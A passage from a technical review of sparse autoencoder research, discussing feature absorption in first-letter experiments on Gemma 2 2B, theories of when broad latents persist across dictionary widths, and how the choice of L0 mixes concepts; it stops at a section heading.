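Raising L0 in an ordinary autoencoder is not a reliable substitute for groups. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on artificial mixtures of curved concepts and varied the number of active latents. With too few active, the latents broke each concept into pieces. With about four, a small set of latents spanned each concept, as the geometric argument would suggest. With more, many redundant latents were active on each input, and no small set covered the concept. In the language model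 Llama 3.1 8B, they mostly found a mixture of local and redundant latents. L0 can therefore be too high as well as too low to keep a multidimensional concept together, and the suitable range will differ between concepts that fill different numbers of dimensions.

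## Broad latents with gaps in the first-letter experiments

If the theory is right, a broad latent should stop firing on some cases as the dictionary grows, and more specific latents should fire on them instead. Chanin and colleagues tested this in *A is for Absorption*, first posted in 2024, using a simple concept, the letter a word starts with. For each letter, they compared single latents with a logistic probe at two dictionary widths and many values of L0.

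### The spelling task

A language model receives each token as a vocabulary entry, without its letters, so it has to learn spelling from text. Gemma 2 2B usually names a token's first letter correctly however long the token is, but its accuracy at spelling out the whole token falls with length.

Each prompt contains a few solved examples and then an unfinished line such as "dog has the first letter:". Chanin and colleagues read the activation vector at the word itself, "dog" in this example. They used only tokens made of English letters, with or without a leading space. They trained the 26 probes on 80 percent of these tokens and evaluated both probes and latents on the rest.

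The labels are complete because anyone can read the first letter off any token in the vocabulary. If a "starts with S" latent is inactive on a word that starts with S, the latent has missed it. A miss is harder to establish for a harmfulness latent, since a text labelled harmful may be mislabelled or borderline. Complete labels therefore let researchers measure recall properly. Most earlier work looked at the texts on which a latent is most active, or measured only precision, and neither method can show what a latent misses.

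The main experiments use every Gemma Scope dictionary with 16,384 or 65,536 latents for the model's residual stream. These are JumpReLU dictionaries, with several values of L0 at each width. To check that the results did not depend on one model or one type of autoencoder, Chanin and colleagues also trained dictionaries with an L1 penalty on the first eight layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK dictionaries on Llama.

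### Counting splits with k-sparse probes

In one dictionary for the model's first layer, with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 105, two latents align with the probe for L. One is active on tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and the other on tokens that start with a capital "L". Chanin and colleagues don't regard this as a problem, because both latents are easy to find and whether one or two is better depends on the purpose.

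They count such splits within a single dictionary, without comparing it to a narrower one. They run $k$-sparse probes with $k$ from 1 to 15. The latent added at step $k+1$ counts as part of a split if

$$F_1(k+1) - F_1(k) > 0.03 .$$

For L, the second latent raises F1 by about 0.08, and every later one adds less than 0.01. For N, no additional latent adds even 0.01, so N counts as unsplit. Any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 gives similar results. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, uses the same rule. *Tree SAE* also uses it, but counts a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 is above 0.4.

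The threshold implies a minimum size for a split. Suppose the main latent for a letter has no false alarms and a recall of 0.68, which gives an F1 of 0.81. A second latent then has to cover more than 4 percent of the letter's words to raise F1 by 0.03. A latent for a single word covers far less than that, so it doesn't count as a split under this rule. Yet many such latents, each taking one word away from the main latent, could together lower its recall substantially.

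### The word "short"

In a layer 3 dictionary with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 59, one latent looks like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. In one sample prompt, it is active on every S word except "short", although the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Another latent, which responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT", is active on that word instead.

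This is the latent mentioned earlier, which adds about as much of the S direction as the main latent usually does, despite a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe. Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model uses this contribution by removing latents one at a time and measuring the change in

$$m = g_y - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g_l ,$$

where $g_l$ is the model's output score for the capital letter $l$ and $y$ is the correct letter. They set a latent's activation to zero but kept the dictionary's reconstruction error in the activation vector, so that nothing else changed. Removing the "short" latent lowered $m$ by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. A drop of 6 makes "S" about 400 times less probable relative to a typical wrong letter.

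The "short" latent presumably also carries the word's meaning, so its effect might have come from some other part of its direction. To rule this out, Chanin and colleagues repeated the test after taking the probe direction out of the latent:

$$d' = d - (d \cdot p)\,p ,$$

where $p$ is the probe direction with length 1. They then removed only the remainder, $d'$, and left the S component in place. The effect disappeared. With a cosine of 0.12, the S component makes up only 1.4 percent of the squared length of the decoder direction, yet the effect on the first letter depends on it.

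This is a clear case of feature absorption, and the gap it leaves in the main latent is easy to overlook. Someone who reads the texts on which the main latent is most active will see words that start with S and conclude that the latent detects all such words. Chanin and colleagues worry that a researcher could make the same mistake with deception, finding a latent that is active only on deceptive text and never learning which kinds of deception it misses.

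### Why sparsity rewards the gap

The earlier example of dogs and breeds showed how the L1 penalty tilts a specific latent's decoder direction towards the broad concept. Chanin and colleagues add what happens in the encoder. Let $f_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ the direction for everything else about the word "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. The activation vector is $f_1$ for other S words and $f_1 + f_2$ for "short". Consider two latents with encoder directions $e_1, e_2$ and decoder directions $d_1, d_2$ given by

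$$e_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \qquad e_2 = f_2, \qquad d_1 = f_1, \qquad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1 .$$

At $\delta = 0$ there is no absorption, and at $\delta = 1$ it is complete.

As $\delta$ increases, the "short" latent supplies more of the S direction. If the S latent stayed fully active on "short", the reconstruction would contain too much of $f_1$. The term $-\delta f_2$ in the S latent's encoder prevents this by lowering its activation on "short", without affecting any other S word:

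| Input | Probability | S latent | "Short" latent | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another S word, $f_1$ | $p_{10}$ | $1$ | $0$ | $f_1$ |
| "Short", $f_1 + f_2$ | $p_{11}$ | $1-\delta$ | $1$ | $(1-\delta)f_1 + f_2 + \delta f_1 = f_1 + f_2$ |
| Neither | $p_{00}$ | $0$ | $0$ | $0$ |

The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$, so only the sparsity penalty changes. Its average is

$$\mathbb{E}[z_1 + z_2] = p_{10} + p_{11}(2 - \delta),$$

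which falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. If the broad feature is present on 25 percent of inputs and the specific one on 5 percent, the average falls from 0.30 to 0.25. (If $d_2$ has to have length 1, complete absorption saves 0.59 on each "short" instead of 1, but the incentive is in the same direction.)

In the derivation, the S latent's decoder direction remains exactly $f_1$ however many words the latent loses, so the decoder's cosine with $f_1$ can miss the problem. The encoder's cosine with $f_1$ falls to 0.71 after one word has been completely absorbed, and to 0.30 after ten. In real dictionaries the encoder may change less, because a JumpReLU threshold also sets small positive activations to zero. Chanin and colleagues suggest using a mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder as a sign of absorption, although a mismatch can have other causes.

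As Shi and colleagues point out, this argument only compares dictionaries within one family, so it doesn't prove that the best possible dictionary absorbs. Toy experiments help because training could have found any solution, including one outside that family. Chanin and colleagues generated activations from four perpendicular features and trained a dictionary with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only together with another, training produced the absorption pattern. The dictionary had a latent for every feature, so the cause cannot be a lack of width, which is what causes feature hedging. A BatchTopK dictionary, which has no L1 penalty, also absorbed in a similar experiment with 12 features.

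In both of these experiments every feature had a fixed strength. When the strength of the broad feature varied, the gap was often only partial:

| Broad feature | Specific feature | Broad latent | Specific latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The specific latent supplies a fixed proportion of the broad direction, and the broad latent makes up any shortfall. Variation in strength can therefore keep a broad latent active but unreliable. An F1 score based on $z_i > 0$ still counts a partly absorbed latent as active, but a monitor that raises an alarm only above, say, 0.5 would miss every case in the last three rows.

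The broad latent can activate more weakly in the presence of the specific feature even if that feature sometimes occurs without the broad one. When 5 percent of the specific feature's occurrences came without the broad feature, the broad latent's activation was 0.67 when both features were present and 1.00 when the broad feature occurred alone.

### Measuring the absorption rate

To find out how common cases like "short" are, Chanin and colleagues apply the following procedure to each letter:

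1. Find the letter's main latents, meaning the best single latent and any others that count as splits.
2. Collect the test words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are inactive. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
3. Estimate how removing each active latent would change $m$. They use integrated gradients, a faster approximation to removing latents one at a time.
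4. Count the word as absorbed if the latent whose removal lowers $m$ most has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe, and if its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of the letter's words that the probe classifies correctly.

Chanin and colleagues expect this measure to underestimate absorption because it leaves out words for which several latents share the S direction and words on which the main latent is still weakly active. But the cosine condition is very loose. In 2,304 dimensions, about one random direction in nine has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe, whereas most of the absorbing latents they found have a cosine of 0.05 to 0.15. They describe the condition as a filter that takes little compute, and rely on the latent's effect on the output. However, the procedure doesn't repeat the projection test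 they used for "short", so a latent that helps with spelling through some other part of its direction could also be counted as absorbing. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has estimated how often the measure gives false positives.

The procedure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where removing latents at the word itself no longer has much effect. *SAEBench* avoids this with a version that needs no removal experiment. It measures how much of the probe direction each latent contributes. For latent $i$, this share is

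$$\frac{z_i\,(d_i \cdot p)}{x \cdot p} .$$

This version is faster and works at every layer. Chanin and colleagues describe the same alternative but preferred removal because it shows that the model uses the information the absorbing latent carries. The share can also reveal partial absorption if the main latents are allowed a small contribution. Chanin and colleagues consider the stricter rule better for judging whether a latent works as a classifier, since a weakly active latent still detects its concept.

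### Results by width and L0

None of the Gemma Scope dictionaries had first-letter latents that matched the probes in average F1. How far they fell short depended on both L0 and width:

| Measure | Effect of L0 | 65,536 latents compared with 16,384 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Higher at low L0 | No trend stated |
| Recall | Lower at low L0 | No trend stated |
| F1 | Best at 25–50 in layers 0–12 and 50–100 in layers 13–25 | Lower |
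| Splits per letter | More at low L0 | No trend stated |
| Absorption rate | Higher at low L0 | Higher |
| Success in changing the letter | Best at 75–150 | Lower |

Chanin and colleagues plot the absorption rates without listing them, but Shi and colleagues put the highest averages at about 0.35, roughly a third of the words the probe gets right. The rate varied widely between letters, with no clear pattern across layers. The dictionaries for Qwen and Llama showed absorption too.

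The narrower width did better on F1, absorption and changing the letter. A low L0 increases absorption and lowers recall, while a high L0 lowers precision, so F1 is highest in between. Chanin and colleagues warn against taking these ranges as optimal, because they average over letters that behave differently. F1 peaks at an L0 of about 30 to 50 for many letters, but at the lowest available L0 for rare letters such as Z. A likely reason is that false positives lower F1 more when a concept is rare, so high precision matters more.

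The last row of the table comes from an experiment in layers 0 to 9. Chanin and colleagues set the latent for a word's true first letter to zero and the latent for another, randomly chosen letter to its usual activation. In the best dictionaries, which were in layers 7 to 9, this often made the model answer with the new letter. But the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others, which the average doesn't show. Absorption may explain some of the failures. If the true letter's latent is already inactive on a word, setting it to zero doesn't remove the information about the letter.

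Absorption probably increases with width because a wider dictionary has latents for more individual words, and each of these can stop the letter latent from firing on its word. If Templeton and colleagues' rule about frequency holds for words, common words get their own latents first, so the letter latent's first gaps are on common words. The problem would then be worse in use than in the experiment, because common words make up most of the cases in ordinary text. Chanin and colleagues took their test words from the vocabulary and appear to have given a common word like "short" no more weight than a rare one.

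The comparison covers only a fourfold difference in width. It doesn't show that the match keeps improving in dictionaries narrower than 16,384 latents, where hedging should mix each letter with other concepts. It also uses one public collection, so the two widths at a given layer may differ partly because of chance differences in training, although the comparison covers many layers and values of L0.

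### The probe as a standard

One objection is that a probe is an unfair standard for a latent, because the probe is trained on the task used to test the latent. Chanin and colleagues reply that they judge only latents whose examples make them look like first-letter detectors. Such a latent should detect the first letter it appears to detect, and if it doesn't, the natural description of it is wrong.

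A latent also has the same form as a probe, since an encoder row with a bias is a linear classifier. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* proves that one ReLU latent can separate a concept from everything else exactly when the smallest convex region around the concept's activation vectors does not overlap the smallest convex region around the others. A linear probe can classify perfectly under the same condition. So where the probe does well, a latent could in principle do equally well, and its shortfall comes from the training objective.

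Shi and colleagues raise the deeper difficulty that a probe direction need not be one of the model's own units. Perhaps the model stores "short" as a single feature that includes its spelling and has no general feature for starting with S. The S latent's inactivity on "short" would then reflect the model correctly. The removal experiment is evidence against the simplest version of this idea, because the model's answer on "short" depends on the same direction that the probe found across all S words. Changing the letter latents also changes the answer for many words. Both results suggest that later layers read first letters from shared directions, at least when a prompt asks for them. Neither shows whether earlier layers represent the letter separately from the word. This distinction matters little to someone who wants to detect S words with one latent, because the latent misses "short" in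 either case.

### From spelling to other concepts

First letters are an unusual concept. Every word has exactly one first letter, and "short" starts with S in every context, so the hierarchy is strict. The same token also recurs often in the model's input, which makes a latent for that token an efficient way to store its spelling. Meanings are seldom tied so closely to single tokens.

Two later studies found related problems outside spelling. Dalili and Mahdavi used an extension of the first-letter test and found family absorption of 46.4 percent in the best ordinary dictionary. That figure includes partial absorption, so it isn't comparable with the rate of 0.35. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) describes a "soft" form of absorption, in which the parent latent stays active but tends to weaken as the child latent gets stronger. This occurred even in Matryoshka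 dictionaries, whose nested design reduces complete gaps. Its tests used no labels and measured the similarity between concepts with image embeddings instead of human ratings.

The toy experiments suggest which concepts are most at risk of absorption. "Awful" usually signals a negative review, but "awfully good" does not, and negative sentiment varies in strength. Exceptions and varying strength each led to partial absorption in the toy dictionaries, so a sentiment latent may often activate weakly on such words rather than not at all. Harmfulness may be closer to spelling, because a request for instructions to build a bomb is harmful in nearly every context. A dictionary wide enough to have a latent for such requests could leave the general harmfulness latent inactive on them.

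## Whether the broad latent returns in still larger dictionaries

The first-letter experiments compared only two widths, 16,384 and 65,536, and the broad latents had more gaps at the larger one. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg predict in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that this trend eventually reverses, and that a broad latent that loses cases at middle widths regains them once the dictionary is large enough. They trained dictionaries at nine widths and found examples of this. However, their larger dictionaries also had more latents active at once, which may have caused the return, rather than their width.

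### The recovery principle

Peng and colleagues assume that a model builds every representation from a fixed stock of $N$ "atomic features", of which at most $K$ are present in any one text:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\, a_i, \qquad s_i \ge 0 .$$

Here $a_i$ is the direction of a feature and $s_i$ is its strength. $N$ is unknown and probably much larger than any dictionary. According to the recovery principle, a dictionary with too few latents has latents for the most common features, rather than for mixtures, and leaves out the rare ones. A wider dictionary keeps these latents and adds latents for rarer features.

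Let $p_i$ be the share of texts that contain feature $i$, and number the features from most to least common. A dictionary with $M$ latents recovers feature $i$ if

$$p_i \;\ge\; C \sum_{j=M+1}^{N} p_j .$$

The sum is the combined frequency of all features beyond the $M$ most common, and $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $M$ or $N$. A feature is recovered if some latent has a cosine with $a_i$ above a chosen level and detects the feature with an F1 above that same level.

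Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with a person who has a tiny vocabulary and sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. One word for the pair would save space, but describing a tree in a field would then take that word plus a second word for "no sidewalk", so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more useful.

The proof assumes that the dictionary allows $K$ active latents per text, where $K$ is the number of atomic features present, and that its reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible at its width. It also assumes that each feature sometimes occurs without any given other feature, and that feature strengths vary over their whole range.

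A hierarchy breaks the condition that features occur separately, since "dog" never occurs without "pet". A separate theorem therefore covers families of one parent and two children, with exactly one child present whenever the parent is. If such a family is common enough, the dictionary has one latent for the parent and one for each child. This adds a last stage, reached in wide dictionaries, to the merging and splitting described earlier.

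In the earlier example of dogs and breeds, split latents had the lower loss because one active latent replaced two. The theorem assumes no penalty for using up to $K$ latents, so that advantage disappears. The parent and child also vary separately in strength, which favours separate latents for the reason given earlier.

The condition on strengths rules out absorption as well. For a parent $p$, a child $c$ and any number $\beta$,

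$$s_p a_p + s_c a_c = (s_p + \beta s_c)\,a_p + s_c\,(a_c - \beta a_p).$$

If $\beta$ is negative, the child latent carries part of the parent's direction and the parent latent becomes weaker, which is absorption. But Peng and colleagues let the child be stronger than the parent on some texts, so any negative $\beta$ would sometimes require a negative activation, which latents can't have. In Chanin and colleagues' derivation for the word "short", the parent and child had equal strength, so $\beta = -1$ was possible and reduced the parent latent's activation to zero. The theorem therefore excludes data on which absorption adds no reconstruction error. In Dorrell's analysis of the L1 penalty, a similar condition prevents absorption.

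$\beta$ can still be positive, so in a hierarchy the theorem guarantees a high F1 but does not determine the latent's direction. For example, if $\beta = 1$ and the feature directions are perpendicular with length 1, the child latent's cosine with $a_c$ is only 0.71.

### Persistence across nine widths

Peng and colleagues tested their predictions on two text embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector of 3,072 or 4,096 numbers. They embedded about 90 million questions, answers and passages from 13 data sets and trained TopK autoencoders on the vectors, doubling the width each time from 512 up to 131,072. They set $k$, the number of active latents, to 32 for widths up to 4,096, 64 for widths from 8,192 to 32,768, and 128 for the two largest widths.

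They call a latent persistent if every larger dictionary has a partner for it with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, and no two latents share a partner. At a width of 4,096, 72.6 percent of the Gemini latents and 69.4 percent of the Nemotron latents were persistent. For Gemini, they also trained second dictionaries from different seeds, and others with $k = 128$:

| Width | Original $k$ | Shared with a second seed | Persistent, original $k$ | Persistent, $k = 128$ |
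|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 58.7% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 39.3% |

At a width of 32,768, two dictionaries that differ only in their seed share 54.5 percent of their latents, so the 48.5 percent that persist when the width changes is close to the most one could expect. At a width of 512, dictionaries with different seeds share 91.8 percent, but only 59.2 percent persist. Compared with changing the seed, changing the width therefore loses the most latents in the narrowest dictionaries, which should have the most merged latents.

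A decoder cosine of 0.7 is too loose to distinguish persistence from splitting. In the example of dogs and breeds, every split latent had a cosine of at least 0.71 with the family latent, so one of them would count as its partner. The correlation between activations is a better test. It is about 0.32 if one latent is active on only a tenth of another's texts, although each half of an even split would still just reach 0.7. When Peng and colleagues required a correlation of 0.7 instead of a cosine, 59.7 percent of the Gemini latents and 66.4 percent of the Nemotron latents at width 4,096 persisted. So most latents at this width seem to keep most of their cases, but broad latents could still be overrepresented among those that don't.

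The recovery principle also predicts that common latents persist more often than rare ones. At widths of 16,384 to 65,536, a latent's frequency predicted its persistence with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.92, though the relationship was weaker in the smallest dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text should also share the features common in both collections. At a width of 16,384, pairs of such dictionaries shared 26 to 59 percent of their directions. As a baseline, pairs of collections shared at most 15 percent of their principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most.

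### Broad and narrow categories with labels

To test the return of parent latents directly, Peng and colleagues used three labelled hierarchies:

| Data | Size | Broad categories | Narrower categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| English words | 200,000 words | 26 first letters | 216 two-letter beginnings |
| Cities | 69,182 cities | 6 continents | 87 countries |
| Species names | 123,495 species | 4 kingdoms | Phyla, classes, orders, families and genera |

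For each category, the latent and activation threshold with the highest F1 were chosen on one half of the data, and F1 was then computed on the other half. F1, averaged over both models and the categories at each level, generally rose with dictionary width and peaked at 65,536 or 131,072 latents. This held for continents and kingdoms as well as for countries and genera, so on average a narrow dictionary was not the best match for the broad categories.

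The geographical result depends on how the experimenters posed the task. They used questions such as "what continent is [city] in", because without the question no dictionary had a latent that reliably detected the continent. A broad latent may therefore reliably detect its category only when the text makes that category relevant.

Peng and colleagues also searched the Gemini dictionary of 131,072 latents for hierarchies without using labels. They found 114,762 pairs in which a broader latent is usually active when a narrower one is, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. Broad and narrow latents clearly coexist, but a pair could qualify even if the broad latent was inactive on nearly 30 percent of the narrow one's texts. The search also can't find broad latents that have disappeared.

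### Words that start with "a"

The clearest example of a loss and return is the Gemini latent for words that start with "a". Its F1 first falls as the dictionary grows and then rises again. The table gives recall on words with four different beginnings:

| Width | Latent | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | "a" | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | "a" | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
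| 2,048 | "ab" | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 131,072 | "a" | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 131,072 | "ab" | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At a width of 2,048, the "a" latent misses most words that start with "ab", "ap" or "as", and each of these beginnings has its own latent. At 131,072, there is still an "ab" latent, active on 75 percent of "ab" words, but the "a" latent is now active on 95 percent of them, so the two are active together on at least 70 percent.

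A search by cosine would have missed all this. Peng and colleagues wrote the latent directions in the narrower dictionaries as combinations of those in the widest one. The weight on the widest dictionary's "a" direction is 0.91 for the "a" latent at width 512 and 0.92 at width 2,048. These weights are close to cosines because the directions for different beginnings are nearly perpendicular in the widest dictionary. The "a" latent therefore kept almost the same direction while its recall on "ab" words fell by three quarters. The change shows up in the "ab" latent, whose direction at width 2,048 includes the "a" direction with a weight of 0.36, which is the pattern of absorption.

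### The effect of allowing more active latents

The dictionaries with 512 to 4,096 latents all had $k = 32$ latents active at once, so recall fell between 512 and 2,048 latents as the width grew and $k$ stayed fixed. The recovery is harder to attribute, because the dictionary with 131,072 latents is 64 times wider than the one with 2,048 and also has four times as many latents active.

Peng and colleagues checked this by training dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 32,768 latents with $k = 128$, the value used at the two largest widths. With $k = 128$ at all five widths, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from too tight a limit on the number of active latents.

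This control didn't include a dictionary of 2,048 latents with $k = 128$, although the one with 4,096 is close. More importantly, it didn't include a dictionary of 131,072 latents with $k = 32$. If the "a" latent in that dictionary also had high recall, width alone would be enough to restore the parent. Without that test, the experiments show that a very wide dictionary can have both parent and child latents when enough latents are allowed to be active, but not that widening a dictionary at a fixed L0 ever restores a lost parent. The widest Gemini dictionary also trained for twice as many steps as the others, which could have contributed to the parent's return.

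### How a wrong L0 mixes concepts

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) explains why too few active latents would have this effect. In one example, a feature $f_1$ occurs alone on 40 percent of inputs and together with $f_2$ on another 40 percent, while $f_2$ never occurs alone. Only one latent may be active on each input. With latents along $f_1$ and $f_2$, the average squared error is 0.4, because the dictionary misses one feature whenever both are present. Pointing the first latent along $0.6f_1 + 0.4f_2$ lowers the error to 0.154.

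The features in this example are a parent and a child, so split latents along $f_1$ and $f_1 + f_2$ would remove the error entirely, as with dogs and breeds. If a higher L0 allows two latents to be active at once, separate latents for $f_1$ and $f_2$ also have no error, so splitting no longer gives a lower error.

Mixing is not limited to hierarchies. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated data from 50 perpendicular features with random correlations, of which 11 were present on average, and trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 50 latents:

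- With L0 at the correct value of 11, the latents matched the true features.
- With L0 at 18, some latents mixed features, but many were still correct.
- With L0 at 5, every latent mixed correlated features, and those for common features were the worst.

At an L0 of 5, the trained dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features. Researchers often judge autoencoders by their reconstruction error at a given L0. If L0 is too low, the dictionary with the wrong latents scores better on this test.

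In a smaller experiment, each input contained about two of five features on average, and training began from the correct dictionary with L0 set slightly too low, at 1.8. The latents for four of the features gained a positive component along the fifth if it tended to occur with them, and a negative component if it tended to be absent when they were present. There was no mixing if the features were uncorrelated. Negative components are a particular problem in language, where most topics exclude most others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative Harry Potter component.

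They also prove that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error if some inputs contain more features than the number of latents allowed to be active. This theorem doesn't require correlated features, which seems to conflict with the experiment. The theorem assumes that the autoencoder has no biases, which may explain the difference. A decoder bias can supply the average of the missing features, so the autoencoder has only their correlations left to exploit.

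### Choosing L0

The correct L0 of a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the dictionary itself. If many latents contain a share of the same feature, their directions become more similar. They therefore compute the average absolute cosine between all pairs of decoder directions,

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right| ,$$

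for dictionaries trained with different values of L0, and look for the lowest value. In the toy model with 50 features, the minimum was at the correct L0 of 11.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained dictionaries of 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For Llama, $c_{\text{dec}}$ had a clear minimum, but for layer 5 of Gemma it was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 and rose sharply only at low L0. In both models the sharp rise began at an L0 of about 200, which was also where classifiers trained on 16 latents did best. Most public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, which they consider too low.

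They describe the method as better for ruling out a bad L0 than for finding the best one. The best value may differ between latents in the same dictionary. In layer 12 of Gemma, an L0 of 750 seemed to make some latents cleaner and others more mixed. JumpReLU autoencoders, which learn a separate threshold for each latent, lost less probing performance at high L0 than BatchTopK autoencoders.

An L0 near 200 also may not be the best for matching one latent to a concept. In the first-letter experiments on Gemma 2 2B, the average F1 of single latents was highest at an L0 of 25 to 100, depending on the layer. Those experiments used a different collection of dictionaries, and a classifier on 16 latents can make up for gaps in any one latent. The L0 with the least mixing may also allow too many false positives for a detector built on one latent.

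Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results suggest that if L0 has to change during training, it is better to start high and lower it. In their toy model, the autoencoder still learned the true features when they lowered L0 from 20 to the correct 11, but many latents stayed mixed when they raised it from 2 to 11.

The correct L0 also depends on the dictionary's width. In a toy dictionary with only 25 latents for the 50 features, the best L0 was about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features that were present at once. The latents still contained some of the remaining features, as expected from hedging. A wider dictionary can represent more of what is present in a text, so it needs more active latents.

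This may explain the loss of the "a" latent. A limit of 32 active latents could be high enough for a dictionary of 512 but too low for one of 2,048, which would then use fewer active latents by combining "a" with "ab". If so, comparing widths at a fixed L0, as Leask and colleagues did with GPT-2, overstates the effect of width on splitting.

Setting $k = 128$ at every width also affects the comparison, because in a dictionary of 512 latents it makes a quarter of them active on every text. In Peng and colleagues' Gemini dictionaries, the share of latents at width 512 that persisted in all the larger dictionaries fell from 59.2 to 43.2 percent when $k$ rose from 32 to 128, which suggests that 128 is too high at that width. Separating the effects of width and L0 would require testing several values of $k$ at each width, including low values at the largest widths.

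### From embeddings to language models

Peng and colleagues' evidence comes from embeddings of whole texts, and they suggest testing the residual stream next. For the word task, they embedded each word on its own, whereas a language model's residual stream has a separate vector for every token in the context. In Gemma 2 2B, absorption was still increasing between 16,384 and 65,536 latents. This doesn't contradict the prediction, since the broad latent might return only in a larger dictionary or at a higher L0, but there is no direct evidence that it returns in a language model's residual stream.

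Peng and colleagues treat the latents of their widest dictionary, which has 131,072, as the atomic features when they describe a latent at width 2,048 as a mixture of "a" and "ab". A dictionary of a million latents might show that those latents are mixtures too. The finding that the "a" latent returns doesn't depend on this choice of reference, because recall is calculated from the spelling of the words.

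The mathematical guarantee covers only very common features. If the frequency of the $i$th most common feature falls as $1/i^2$, the number of guaranteed features grows only as the square root of the width, so a dictionary 256 times wider guarantees about 16 times as many. The constant $C$ is also enormous, above $10^{3000}$ when the proof is worked through with 32 features present at once. Since no frequency exceeds 1, the condition can hold only if the dictionary leaves out practically nothing. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weak, and report that dictionaries trained on simulated data recovered many more features than it covers. The theorem is therefore mainly a reason to expect the pattern, and the evidence that it occurs in practice comes from the experiments.

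Training also does not always find a dictionary as good as the theorem assumes. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), none of 200 training runs on artificial data with 256 true features produced a dictionary that recovered them all. Width did have an effect in the predicted direction. At otherwise equal settings, doubling the number of latents from 256 to 512 raised the share of recovered features from 0.1 to 3.6 percent. Splitting also appeared in 5 of the 20 runs at the larger width.

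The widest dictionaries may also have had too little varied data. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained autoencoders on Llama 3.1 8B and varied the number of different activation vectors in the training data. At the largest training budget, a dictionary of about 128,000 latents needed 160 to 320 million different vectors before its reconstruction stopped improving noticeably. Peng and colleagues' widest Gemini dictionary was trained on about 90 million, each used about 46 times on average. Dictionaries trained on embeddings may need fewer. More varied data would not necessarily help the broad latents, because absorption tended to rise with the number of different vectors in Koriagin and colleagues' dictionaries of 32,000 and 64,000 latents.

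Peng and colleagues attribute the cluster of San Francisco latents in Claude 3 Sonnet to an overly strong sparsity penalty, which led each landmark's latent to include the direction for the city. They predict that with a weaker penalty, a dictionary of the same width would have one latent for San Francisco that stays active on Alcatraz and the Golden Gate Bridge, and the landmark latents would have less similar directions.

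## Single-latent scores across widths for many concepts

Averaged over many labelled concepts, the best single latent usually scores slightly higher in wider dictionaries. Scores for first letters in Gemma 2 2B fell as width grew from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, but that decline may not be typical. Part of the average gain may come from having more latents to choose from, since even dictionaries with random encoder directions score well above guessing.

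### Probe loss in GPT-2

Gao and colleagues introduced such a score, called probe loss. They collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks for properties that a good autoencoder should represent, such as a text's sentiment and language. Probe loss is the lowest cross-entropy loss that any one-latent classifier reaches on each task, averaged over all 61 tasks. A classifier that always gives a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and a perfect classifier has a loss of 0.

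In dictionaries for GPT-2, the loss generally improved as the number of latents grew. It also improved with the number of active latents (L0) up to a point, but was worse at 512. GPT-2's activation vectors have only 768 numbers, so a code with 512 active latents is hardly sparse. Because Gao and colleagues varied width and L0 separately, their results show the effect of width more clearly than a comparison in which both change. They plot the losses without listing them, so the size of the gain is hard to judge.

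The classifier uses each latent's value before TopK sets the small values to zero, so probe loss is the loss of a logistic probe whose direction must be one of the encoder rows. If a latent has a high value on a positive review but narrowly misses the top *k*, that value still counts in its favor, while a monitor that checks whether the latent is active would miss the review. Probe loss could therefore improve with width while F1 falls. Probe loss would still reflect complete absorption of the kind in the derivation for "short", because there the encoder itself gives the absorbed word a low value.

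Gao and colleagues call the metric quite noisy and say it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. In its favour, the score of their GPT-4 dictionaries improved throughout training, even though training uses no labels. The best latents also scored better than the best single coordinates of the residual stream, but those coordinates are a weak baseline if the model stores its features in superposition.

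### The 113 tasks at three widths

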